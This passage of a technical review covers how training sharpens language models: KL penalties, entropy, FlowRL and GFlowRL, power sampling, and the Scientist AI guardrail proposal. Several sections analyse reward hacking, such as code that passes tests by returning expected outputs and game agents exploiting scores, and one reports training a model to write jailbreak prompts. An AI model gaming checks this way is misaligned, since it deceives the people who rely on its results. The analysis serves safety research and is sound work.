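KL-Cov penalizes distance from the version of the model that produced the latest batch of answers, and that version changes as training continues. This slows sharpening but, unlike the earlier KL penalty, doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from the original.

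Later work casts doubt on whether entropy is the right quantity to watch. Cui and colleagues had cautioned that their curve may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data. Liu derives a more general curve with exp(H/κ) in place of exp(H), where κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the ranking of methods by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early and still reached 71% on a standard mathematics test with a 7-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov had the best average score on a smaller model, but on the 7-billion-parameter model its accuracy on the same test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers ran up to the length limit without giving a result.

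Falling entropy is also an imperfect sign that a model is moving toward reward maximization. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that standard clipping lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. Entropy can also rise while a model sharpens. In the flattery example, it rises from 0.33 nats before training to 0.54 at an exponent of 1, because the rare answer is becoming common, then falls to 0.22 at an exponent of 5. A developer who tracked only entropy would mistake the initial rise for healthy exploration.

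### Do checked rewards make the penalty unnecessary?

The main defence of removing the penalty is that a program that checks answers is much harder to fool than a reward model. This is persuasive for competition mathematics, where an exact check tests only whether the final number is right, while a reward model can overrate an answer for its length or tone. Because the check's reward has only two values, no answer can earn an enormous score by mistake, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. *DAPO* also rewrote problems so that every answer is a whole number, which reduces errors in reading the answers.

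A two-valued reward still leaves a problem with ties. Suppose a model's answers to a hard programming task are correct 0.01% of the time, and 0.1% of the time they pass the tests by a trick, such as returning the expected outputs without doing the computation. Both earn the full reward. The KL-penalized optimum keeps their original odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the trick at every exponent, so the penalty doesn't prevent the exploit here, and about 91% of answers are tricks as λ approaches zero. On an easier task, where the model is correct 10% of the time, the same trick would make up only about 1% of answers.

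Without the penalty (λ = 0), the objective no longer fixes those odds. Every mixture of passing answers is equally good, so the training process determines which one the model learns. Cui and colleagues show that a basic policy-gradient update changes an answer's logit in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage. If two answers earn equal rewards, the likelier one therefore gains probability relative to the other. The trick would fade on the easy task but could take over completely on the hard one. Developers have most to gain from training on problems that their models rarely solve, where a trick is also most likely to start out more probable than a genuine solution.

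Exact scoring has failed before, as when Carey's pinball agent trapped the ball to raise its score. Kwa and colleagues recall a 2016 racing game in which an agent earned a high score without finishing the course. In both cases the program correctly measured what its designers had specified, but this was not what they wanted. More recently, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* set out to reduce reward hacking under verifiable rewards as well as human feedback, which suggests that checking by program has not solved the problem.

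The defence is therefore strong where the check covers nearly everything people want, as with a numerical answer. It is weaker for software, where tests cover only some inputs, and weaker still for agents that act over many steps, because checking the final result reveals little about the steps that led to it. A developer who applies a penalty-free recipe from mathematics to those tasks still places no limit on the exponent, but has much less reason to trust the reward.

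### Drift toward maximization, and the part competition plays

Removing the penalty moves the model toward reward maximization, because the exponent, previously set in advance to a finite value, now depends on how long training runs. A developer who uses more computing power for training therefore also sharpens the model more, perhaps without treating this as a decision about temperature. Clipping and early stopping still slow the process, but neither ties the model to its starting point.

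Two facts count against calling the penalty's removal a simple loss of caution. Developers changed the reward at the same time, from a learned model with unknown errors to a bounded check, and for mathematics the combination may be no riskier than what it replaced. They also worked hard to keep their models from becoming too sharp, but they did so because entropy collapse hurt performance, so they would stop wherever extra sharpness improved performance.

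None of these papers cites competition as its reason for dropping the penalty. *DAPO* calls the penalty unnecessary, and Cui and colleagues found that it lowered performance. A laboratory with no competitors would have the same reasons to drop it, and would also save the compute needed to run a reference model alongside the one in training. Competition probably affected how quickly the practice spread. *DAPO* presents its result as an improvement on DeepSeek's score on a public benchmark, and a team that lost accuracy by keeping the penalty would score lower on the same benchmark. Such benchmarks don't measure closeness to a reference model, so dropping a penalty that lowers accuracy improves a team's score whether or not the team feels pressure from rivals.

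## FlowRL: training a language model to match rewards instead of maximizing them

Developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty largely because it seemed unnecessary or lowered accuracy. They are unlikely to adopt a reward-proportional method unless it scores about as well as the reward-maximizing methods it would replace. *FlowRL* tests whether a reward-proportional method can score that well. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Microsoft Research and other institutions trained language models on mathematics and programming with a loss taken from GFlowNets, and compared them with models trained to maximize reward.

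### From a reward to a loss

Each answer y to a problem x receives a single number r, which in mathematics depends on whether the final result is correct. FlowRL uses this number to define a target distribution over all possible answers:

target(y) = exp(β · r) / Z(x)

The normalizing sum Z(x), also called the partition function, runs over too many answers to compute directly, so FlowRL trains a small three-layer network to estimate log Z(x) from the language model's internal representation of the problem.

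If the language model π matched the target exactly, log Z(x) + log π(y) would equal β · r for every answer. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. For answers drawn from the current model, reducing this loss changes the model, on average, in the same direction as reducing its KL divergence from the target.

The researchers modified this basic loss for long chains of reasoning. They multiplied the target by π_ref(y), the answer's probability under the original model, which thus becomes the base distribution. They also replaced r with a normalized reward r̂. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and r̂ is an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so answers of up to 8,000 tokens made the gradients explode. Dividing the log-probabilities by the answer's length L prevents this. Finally,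 training reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model, and a weight w corrects for the mismatch. It is the answer's current probability divided by its earlier one, with limits that keep it close to 1. The finished loss is

loss = w · [ log Z(x) + (1/L) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β · r̂ ]²

The exponent β multiplies the normalized reward r̂. Without the division by L, the loss would be zero when π(y) equals π_ref(y) · exp(β · r̂) / Z(x). This distribution is also the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with λ = 1/β, so FlowRL brings back the reference model that other recipes had dropped. FlowRL uses β = 15, so λ is only about 0.067.

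### The odds at β = 15

Suppose the reward has two values and a fraction p of the group's answers is correct. After normalization, the rewards for correct and incorrect answers differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), whatever the two original values were. If four of the eight answers are correct, the gap is 2, and the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by exp(15 · 2), or about 11 trillion. If only one of the eight is correct, the gap is 3.02 and the factor is about 5 × 10^19. The effective exponent therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model, so it changes as the model improves.

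Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length raises the exponent much further, because the average per token must now reach the value that the total had to reach before. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all answers have the same length, the effective exponent is β times that length. For answers of 1,000 tokens, exp(30) becomes exp(30,000).

A perfectly trained FlowRL model would therefore almost never give an incorrect answer to a problem it could solve. It would sample correct answers in roughly the same relative proportions as the original model. A reward maximizer that samples among answers tied for the highest reward behaves the same way, and any variety comes from those ties rather than from lower-reward answers.

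### Results against maximizing methods

For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared FlowRL with three reward-maximizing methods: GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and REINFORCE++ is a simpler method without one. In the table below, the mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks.

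| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 887 | 80.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 1208 | 76.6 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 1403 | 82.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1314 | 80.1 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1549 | 83.3 |

FlowRL leads in every column, but its advantage in mathematics comes mostly from the MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad benchmarks. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5, below GRPO's 64.5. On AIME 2024, the larger FlowRL model scored 24.0, below PPO's 26.9.

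There are also stronger maximizers than these baselines. DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024 with a base model of the same size, though the two runs differ in more than their losses. In programming, Liu and colleagues compared 14-billion-parameter models with DeepCoder, whose developers used an improved version of GRPO. DeepCoder's Codeforces rating was 1936 and FlowRL's was 1904, so FlowRL did not keep its lead against a carefully tuned maximizer.

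The researchers also tested the 7-billion-parameter mathematics models at two sampling temperatures, with 64 answers per problem. FlowRL's average accuracy was 35.4 at a temperature of 0.6 and 34.6 at 1.0, while GRPO's was 32.8 and 32.4. The untrained model's accuracy fell much further, from 23.0 to 18.2. Raising the temperature lowers accuracy most when a model gives substantial probability to poor next words, so FlowRL's small loss suggests that training had sharpened its word choices almost as much as GRPO had.

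### How much variety remained

To measure diversity, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read 16 attempts at each AIME problem and rate their variety from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 attempts used essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means that no approach appeared more than three times. FlowRL scored nearly double PPO, the most varied baseline. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and reported 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO. FlowRL's score falls between "low" and "moderate" on this scale.

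These ratings count approaches whether or not they work. Someone who wants a solution would care more about whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which happened for 56.3% of LiveCodeBench problems with FlowRL and 52.3% with GRPO. That 4.0-point lead is slightly smaller than FlowRL's 4.7-point lead in average accuracy, so there is little sign that the extra variety let FlowRL solve a wider range of programming problems than its higher accuracy explains.

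### What happened when β changed

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model at four values of β. The middle column shows how many times the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer when half the group is correct, before accounting for length.

| β | Factor on the odds | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 490 million | 34.4 |
| 15 | 11 trillion | 35.6 |
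| 30 | 10^26 | 35.1 |

At β = 5, FlowRL did worse than all three maximizing methods. It became competitive only at higher exponents, and it had stopped improving by β = 30. The ablation did not include β = 1, where the factor would be 7.4.

Once answer length is taken into account, however, all four targets are almost indistinguishable from maximization. The differences in score probably reflect how strongly the reward influences training compared with the other terms in the loss, and they don't show how sharply an ideal sampler should choose. GFlowRL, the revised method of Liu and colleagues, scored 37.9 at β = 1 and peaked at 38.2 at β = 8. The score at β = 1 doesn't show that plain proportionality works, because with answers of 1,000 tokens, β = 1 gives an effective exponent of about 1,000.

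### Does the model actually match rewards?

FlowRL's scores show that its loss is useful, but they don't show that the trained model samples in proportion to reward. To check whether the learned partition function mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced the function's output at every step with a random number drawn from a normal distribution. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose slightly, from 35.6 to 36.2, while the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 48.4 to 44.7, still above PPO's. A random normalizer contains no information about the correct distribution, so accurate matching can't explain the smaller model's gains.

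The relative sizes of the terms in the loss suggest another explanation. When half the group is correct, β · r̂ is 15 or −15, while the learned log Z was typically around 0.5. In related runs by Chen and colleagues, the measured divergence from the reference model was at most 0.7. The reward term therefore dominates the update, which raises or lowers an answer's probability roughly in proportion to r̂, much as GRPO does with the same normalized reward. FlowRL may behave more like GRPO than its target distribution suggests, and some of its advantage may come from details such as the weight w. Removing that weight lowered FlowRL's average from 35.6 to 26.7.

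A synthetic test also casts doubt on whether FlowRL matches the reward distribution. Liu and colleagues trained samplers on a target with three separate peaks. After 500 steps, about as long as a typical run on a language model, GRPO had collapsed onto one peak, while FlowRL's samples were still close to uniform. GFlowRL spread its samples across several peaks.

### Estimating the partition function from the batch

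GFlowRL removes the network that learns log Z. That network starts from random values and has to learn everything in a few hundred updates, while the pretrained language model needs only modest changes. In a public log of a FlowRL run, the gradient exceeded one million on 55 of 421 steps, while the gradients for GRPO and GFlowRL stayed below about 6. *GFlowPO* (2026), which applies GFlowNet training to the search for good prompts, also reports that learning log Z was unstable and instead estimates it from each batch.

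The batch estimate relies on the balance condition. If the model matched its target, the quantity in brackets below would equal log Z for every answer, so GFlowRL averages it over the group:

log Z(x) ≈ average of [ β · r + log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ]

GRPO also subtracts a group average to decide which answers to reinforce, and Liu and colleagues note the similarity. They also cap unusually large balance errors. Removing the cap lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 40.9 to 37.0.

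With the cap, GFlowRL had a higher average score than FlowRL at both model sizes (40.9 to 35.6 and 50.4 to 48.4). At 14 billion parameters, GFlowRL's Codeforces rating was 2048, compared with 1936 for DeepCoder. GFlowRL also trained stably on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas FlowRL's training diverged. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GFlowRL averaged 78.3 and GRPO 75.8. On a 235-billion-parameter one, GFlowRL scored 83.4 after 30 training steps and GRPO scored 82.4 after 100.

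Part of GFlowRL's lead on the smaller models may come from sampling more answers per problem in training. Its listed settings use 16, while the original FlowRL experiments used eight. The GFlowRL paper's scores for FlowRL, PPO and GRPO match those in the original paper almost exactly, which suggests that the researchers reused them. The two papers also share authors, so GFlowRL is not an independent replication.

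### Making FlowRL greedier

Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FlowRL, added their greediness parameter α to its loss by putting the term log(α/(1 − α)) inside the squared bracket. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 steps at each of three settings. The greediest, α = 0.9, did best on AIME 2024 and 2025, α = 0.5 did best on AMC 2023, and α = 0.1 did best on MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. They suggest that concentrating on a few promising lines of reasoning helps on very hard problems, while exploration helps on broader benchmarks.

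The evidence for this pattern is weak. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the added term is small. At α = 0.9 it equals 2.2, which at β = 15 has the same effect as lowering every normalized reward by 0.15. A well-trained estimate of log Z would offset it completely. Chen and colleagues also say that reward and distance from the reference model tend to rise with α, but neither rose steadily. From the lowest α to the highest, the average training reward was −0.51, −0.40 and −0.43, and the distance was 0.30, 0.21 and 0.68.

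### Usefulness and safety

The experiments support the claim that a loss designed for reward matching can compete with maximizing methods at a high exponent. They don't show that it is safer, because they measured success on the given reward, not the harm from errors in it. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded harmful behaviour when they trained a model to write prompts that make other models break their safety rules, a form of testing called red-teaming. Its attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on the AdvBench benchmark, compared with 80.1% for the best earlier method. This result is useful to testers, but it also shows that a loss designed to preserve variety can be very effective at finding weaknesses.

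If an exploit and a genuine solution earn the same reward, FlowRL's target keeps their relative odds under the reference model, as the KL-penalized optimum does. Compared with training without a reference model, this somewhat protects rare genuine solutions to hard problems, but it also preserves rare exploits on easy ones.

The protection disappears if an exploit's reward is even slightly higher than a genuine solution's. Suppose half the answers fail and score 0, nearly all the others are genuine and score 1, and an exploit scores 1.1. The standard deviation is about 0.5, so normalization turns the exploit's advantage of 0.1 into 0.2. At β = 15, this multiplies the exploit's odds relative to a genuine solution by exp(3), or about 20, and for answers of 1,000 tokens the factor becomes exp(3,000). Real training would stop far short of that target, so the risk would depend on how long it ran.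 An experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a proxy reward for training and a gold reward for evaluation, could test whether FlowRL's true performance starts to fall later than GRPO's.

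## Power sampling: sharpening a language model without any reward

FlowRL, like the reinforcement learning methods before it, needs a reward. Power sampling sharpens a language model using only the probabilities that the model already gives its own answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The power distribution raises this product to an exponent α and renormalizes:

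π(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Here p(y) is the model's probability of answer y, and Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all answers. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary sampling. In the general formula for reward-proportional sampling, the model is the base distribution, an answer's probability is its reward, and β = α − 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the same distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective when the reward is the answer's log-probability. The penalty's weight is then λ = 1/(α − 1), which is 1/3 for the usual choice of α = 4.

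### Sharpening words and sharpening answers

The sampling temperature, by contrast, acts on one token at a time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing the other 60%. It answers 4 95% of the time after planning and 55% of the time after guessing. Otherwise it answers 5.

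| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 at each step | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, then 5 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Guess 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| All correct answers | 71% | 74% | 86% |

At the first step, low-temperature sampling weights planning by 0.4⁴ and guessing by 0.6⁴, so guessing becomes even more likely. The power distribution weights complete answers, and the most likely complete answer starts with a plan. Ji and colleagues prove that the two kinds of sharpening differ by one factor for each possible next token. This factor is the sum, over all continuations of that token, of each continuation's probability raised to the power α. In the example, it is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing, which is enough to make planning more likely than guessing.

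The power distribution raises the probability of each exact text to a power, even when several texts have the same meaning. If the model could word the planned answer in ten equally likely ways, each wording would have a probability of 3.8%. At α = 4, planning would then make up only 0.1% of draws, and the share of correct answers would be 69%, slightly lower than without sharpening.

### Rewriting an answer piece by piece

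As in FlowRL, Z has too many terms to compute. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoid it with a Markov chain method, which repeatedly revises an answer and needs only the ratio between the old version's probability and the new one's. Their sampler has four steps:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on.
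3. Accept the rewrite or keep the old version, with a probability that depends on both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

min{1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α · q(old) / q(new)}

where q(new) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one, and q(old) is the chance of the reverse. If the model proposed rewrites at its ordinary temperature, this would simplify to [p(new)/p(old)]^(α − 1), capped at 1. At α = 4, the sampler would then accept every rewrite that was more probable than the old version, and one time in eight it would accept a rewrite that was half as probable. With enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution.

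Karan and Du compared power sampling at α = 4 with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. MATH500 tests competition mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures general helpfulness by how often a GPT-4 model picks the tested model's answers over a baseline's. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
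|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
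| Phi-3.5-mini | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

With both Qwen models, GRPO scored three to four points higher than power sampling on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training, and it also led on GPQA. Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval and AlpacaEval with all three models. Its largest lead, 60 points on HumanEval with Phi, exaggerates its advantage because GRPO had lowered that model's programming score and barely improved its mathematics. Much of power sampling's gain can be achieved with low temperature alone, which accounted for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500.

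Power sampling needed 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation for answers averaging 679 tokens. Each rewrite replaces about half of the text so far, so the multiplier grows in proportion to length. An answer ten times as long would therefore need about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

### How the cost fell

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with a direct estimate of the factor that separates the two kinds of sharpening. At each step, their method takes eight candidates for what comes next, writes eight trial continuations of each, and uses the probabilities of those continuations to estimate the factor. The time per question fell most on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, which is the basis for their headline claim of a more than tenfold reduction. It fell least on science questions with another model, from 0.63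 minutes to 0.25. Accuracy was at least as high as with Karan and Du's sampler in every comparison.

In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained the sharpening into the model's weights, which removed almost all the extra computation per question. The model being trained writes 16 candidate answers to each question in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each block. The method drops partial answers with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. It then trains the model on the finished answers, giving most weight to those the frozen copy's power distribution favours. The main run used 300 steps with two questions each, or 9,600 candidate answers, and no answer key.

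On 250 MATH500 problems, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with a single answer and 79.2% with a sampler that used 16 candidates, a gain of 12.4 points. The trained model scored 78.4% with a single answer, 11.6 points above the original. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points.

Potraghloo and colleagues also measured how much training had sharpened the model itself. If training raised the original token probabilities to a power, a plot of the new log-probabilities against the old ones is a line whose slope is that power. In a smaller model that learned from a larger one, the slope was 2.02 after the new method and 1.14 after ordinary distillation. The target exponent was 4, so training had achieved only part of the intended sharpening, although the slope is measured on single tokens and the target applies to whole answers.

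### Do the samplers reach their target?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that power sampling works for a simpler reason than its theory suggests. In the paper's tests, samplers given a realistic amount of compute kept the most probable candidates and discarded the rest, largely regardless of α. They did not converge to the power distribution.

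Much of this failure occurs because the texts are long, so the log-probabilities of two versions of a passage can differ by tens of nats. Under the simplified acceptance rule, a rewrite that is 10 nats less probable has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted at α = 2 and a 1 in 10 trillion chance at α = 4. The sampler therefore moves towards more probable text and then gets stuck. Ji and colleagues' estimate has a similar weakness, because one unusually probable continuation dominates the average.

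Talwar and colleagues also examined Power-SMC, an earlier method by some of the researchers behind the distillation work, which extends many candidates in parallel. With 64 candidates, the effective number of candidates fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. Potraghloo and colleagues report a higher proportion in their own training, where the effective number stayed between 39% and 64% of the 16 candidates.

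Talwar and colleagues tried two simple selection methods to find out whether the theory mattered. Best-of-N generates 16 answers at a low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A variant keeps the four most probable partial answers after every 64 tokens and duplicates them. They also fine-tuned a model directly towards the power distribution with a method they built, Power-RLOO, which came much closer to that distribution than the samplers did. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500, then on GPQA.

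| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, selecting every 64 tokens | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
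| Power-RLOO | Collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, repeated selection achieved 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, it did worse than Power-SMC with every model, while plain best-of-N did slightly better. Matching the target more closely gave the best scores with the Instruct model but did worse than Power-SMC on math with Phi.

On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Power-RLOO collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the power distribution favours short answers. The approximate samplers avoided this problem because they never got close enough to the power distribution. This is strong evidence that the exact power distribution is a poor target for some models, even if approximate versions are useful.

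The critique provides weaker evidence on whether the samplers are worth running, because it did not measure the accuracy of Karan and Du's own sampler, and selecting every 64 tokens closely resembles Power-SMC. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, improve the rewriting method by starting rewrites where the model's uncertainty jumps. These jumps often occur at real decisions, such as the choice between two proof strategies, whereas rewriting from a random point usually changes only details. They report higher scores than best-of-N in most settings when best-of-N used at least as many tokens.

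### The best exponent differs between problems

Karan and Du found α = 4 best on average, with fairly stable accuracy above 2. Ji and colleagues preferred 4 or 5 and saw worse results at 8. But the best exponent varies widely between problems. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH500 problems at α = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem reached its highest accuracy only at 16, another had perfect accuracy by 2, and others did best in between. Compared with choosing the best exponent for each problem, using the usual α = 4 throughout lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The best fixed exponent, α = 2, lowered it by 13.

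In their analysis, correct answers follow the same rule as harmful outputs in the rare-exploit example. Sharpening helps as long as correct answers are more probable on average than incorrect ones, which can change as α rises.

Suppose a model has ten correct texts with a probability of 6% each, one wrong text with 10%, and 300 wrong texts with 0.1% each. The share of correct answers is 60% at α = 1 and rises to 78% at α = 2, as the rare wrong texts nearly disappear. It then falls to 56% at α = 4, 14% at α = 8 and 0.3% at α = 16, as sampling concentrates on the most probable text, which is wrong.

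Xiao and colleagues' adaptive method samples several answers to a question and checks whether the answers that agree are also the more probable ones. It raises α if they are and lowers α if they aren't. The method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for the fixed exponent. However, it also chooses its final answer by majority vote. Ji and colleagues got 78.9% with the same model from a vote among 16 answers without power sampling, so voting may explain more than half of the improvement.

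### Does reinforcement learning mostly sharpen the base model?

According to the sharpening account, reinforcement learning makes a model give its existing good answers more often and rarely teaches it new ones. Part of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Karan and Du cite studies in which base models overtook their trained versions when k was large. In their own tests, power sampling scored well above GRPO for k above 1, and GRPO's answers came from the region to which the base model already assigned the highest probability. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 problems and found that 83% of GRPO's were duplicates, compared with 63% for their sampler.

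A model that training has already sharpened should gain little from a lower temperature, as happened with DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. Its MATH500 score fell from 49.2% to 41.2% in Ji and colleagues' test and did not change in Potraghloo and colleagues' test. Potraghloo and colleagues also applied their distillation to a model that GRPO had raised from 50.25% to 64% on MATH500. It gained another 9.25 points to reach 73.25%, the same score that distillation had achieved without GRPO. They call the two methods complementary, and the combination did help on the harder AIME problems, but GRPO did not improve the final MATH500 score.

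Two methods can get equal scores and still work differently. Power sampling can only favour answers that are already probable, while a checker can reward a correct answer that the model almost never gives. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 1% of the time and a single wrong one 99% of the time. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and λ = 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum gives the correct answer 99.6% of the time. The power distribution at α = 4 gives it about once in 100 million draws. Both distributions reweight the model's existing answers, but in opposite directions. Power-RLOO collapsed on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while GRPO raised the same model to 74% on MATH500, which also suggests that the two approaches work differently.

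Pass@k is also weak evidence about what a model knows. As *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes, pass@k shows only that the model can still reach a correct answer. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

The choice of models is another limitation. Potraghloo and colleagues warn that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves even when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. This fits the sharpening account, because such rewards can't teach the model which answers are right, but it also makes the model an unusual test case. The direct comparisons with GRPO in these papers used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence about longer training on much larger ones. The evidence that training mostly reweights existing answers is good for small models and familiar mathematics, but the evidence that it simply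 amplifies the base model's most probable answers is much weaker.

### The most probable answer and the highest reward

As α grows, power sampling approaches the model's most probable answer, which need not have the highest reward under any measure. Its success therefore doesn't show a reward-proportional sampler becoming a reward maximizer. Because there is no reward to exploit, an answer becomes more likely only if the model already gives it a relatively high probability, and a rare harmful answer usually becomes rarer.

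The distinction is less clear for a model that has already been trained on a reward. Such a model's probabilities partly reflect the reward, so raising them to the power α also multiplies the reward's exponent by α. In the earlier flattery example, with a reward exponent of 1, power sampling at α = 4 would lower the share of flattering answers from 23% to 0.8%, because it also sharpens the reference model's preference for accuracy. With a reward exponent of 5, it would raise the share from 94% to over 99.99%. Ji and colleagues warn that their method could sharpen hazardous knowledge or biases as effectively as mathematical skill, and recommend using it only on models that have had rigorous safety filtering or instruction tuning.

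The speed of these developments matters for control of the exponent, whatever is being sharpened. Karan and Du's sampler needs only token probabilities and the ability to continue a given text, which anyone with a model's weights has. Within a year of their October 2025 paper, a short training run could cut the tokens generated per question from almost nine times the usual number to the length of one ordinary answer. Talwar and colleagues did all their fine-tuning on a single GPU.

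Once the sharpening is in the weights, the exponent isn't listed in the model's settings. An evaluator with access to the original model could still look for the exponent by measuring the slope between the old and new log-probabilities, but the slope depends on the text used. In Potraghloo and colleagues' test, it was 2.02 on answers written by the sharpened model and only 1.21 on answers written by the original.

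## Scientist AI: what sharpening does to a posterior over theories

Power sampling changes which answers a model gives, whereas sharpening in the Scientist AI proposal would change how much probability the system assigns to each theory of how the world works.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the February 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, divides the system into a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory's weight is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood.

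The prior favours short theories, and a theory's prior probability can halve with each extra bit of length. A theory 10 bits longer than another would then have a prior probability 1,024 times lower. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would approximate both the weights and the average, possibly with GFlowNet training. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in specialised fields.

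The system could also act as a guardrail for AI agents and for copies of itself. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action or answer causes harm, and block it if the estimate exceeded a preset threshold.

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action is harmful. Maximum likelihood training selects only for fit to the data, so it may produce a network that relies entirely on the other theory. A Bayesian system such as Scientist AI averages over both. The paper compares this difference to the one between reward maximization, which can settle on any single high-reward strategy, and reward-proportional sampling, which is meant to find all of them. Here a theory corresponds to an output, and its prior times its likelihood corresponds to the reward.

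The posterior over theories can therefore also be raised to a power β. Setting β = 1 gives the Bayesian average, while a very large β puts almost all the weight on the single most probable theory. Two equally probable theories keep equal weights at every exponent, so sharpening would do no damage in the paper's example. It does damage when the theory that predicts harm is the less probable one, because sharpening reduces that theory's weight.

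### Why β = 1 is special

Unlike most rewards, a posterior gives β = 1 a definite meaning. If a system's probabilities are accurate, about one in ten of the theories it gives a 10% probability are correct. Any other exponent changes the 10% to a number that doesn't match this frequency.

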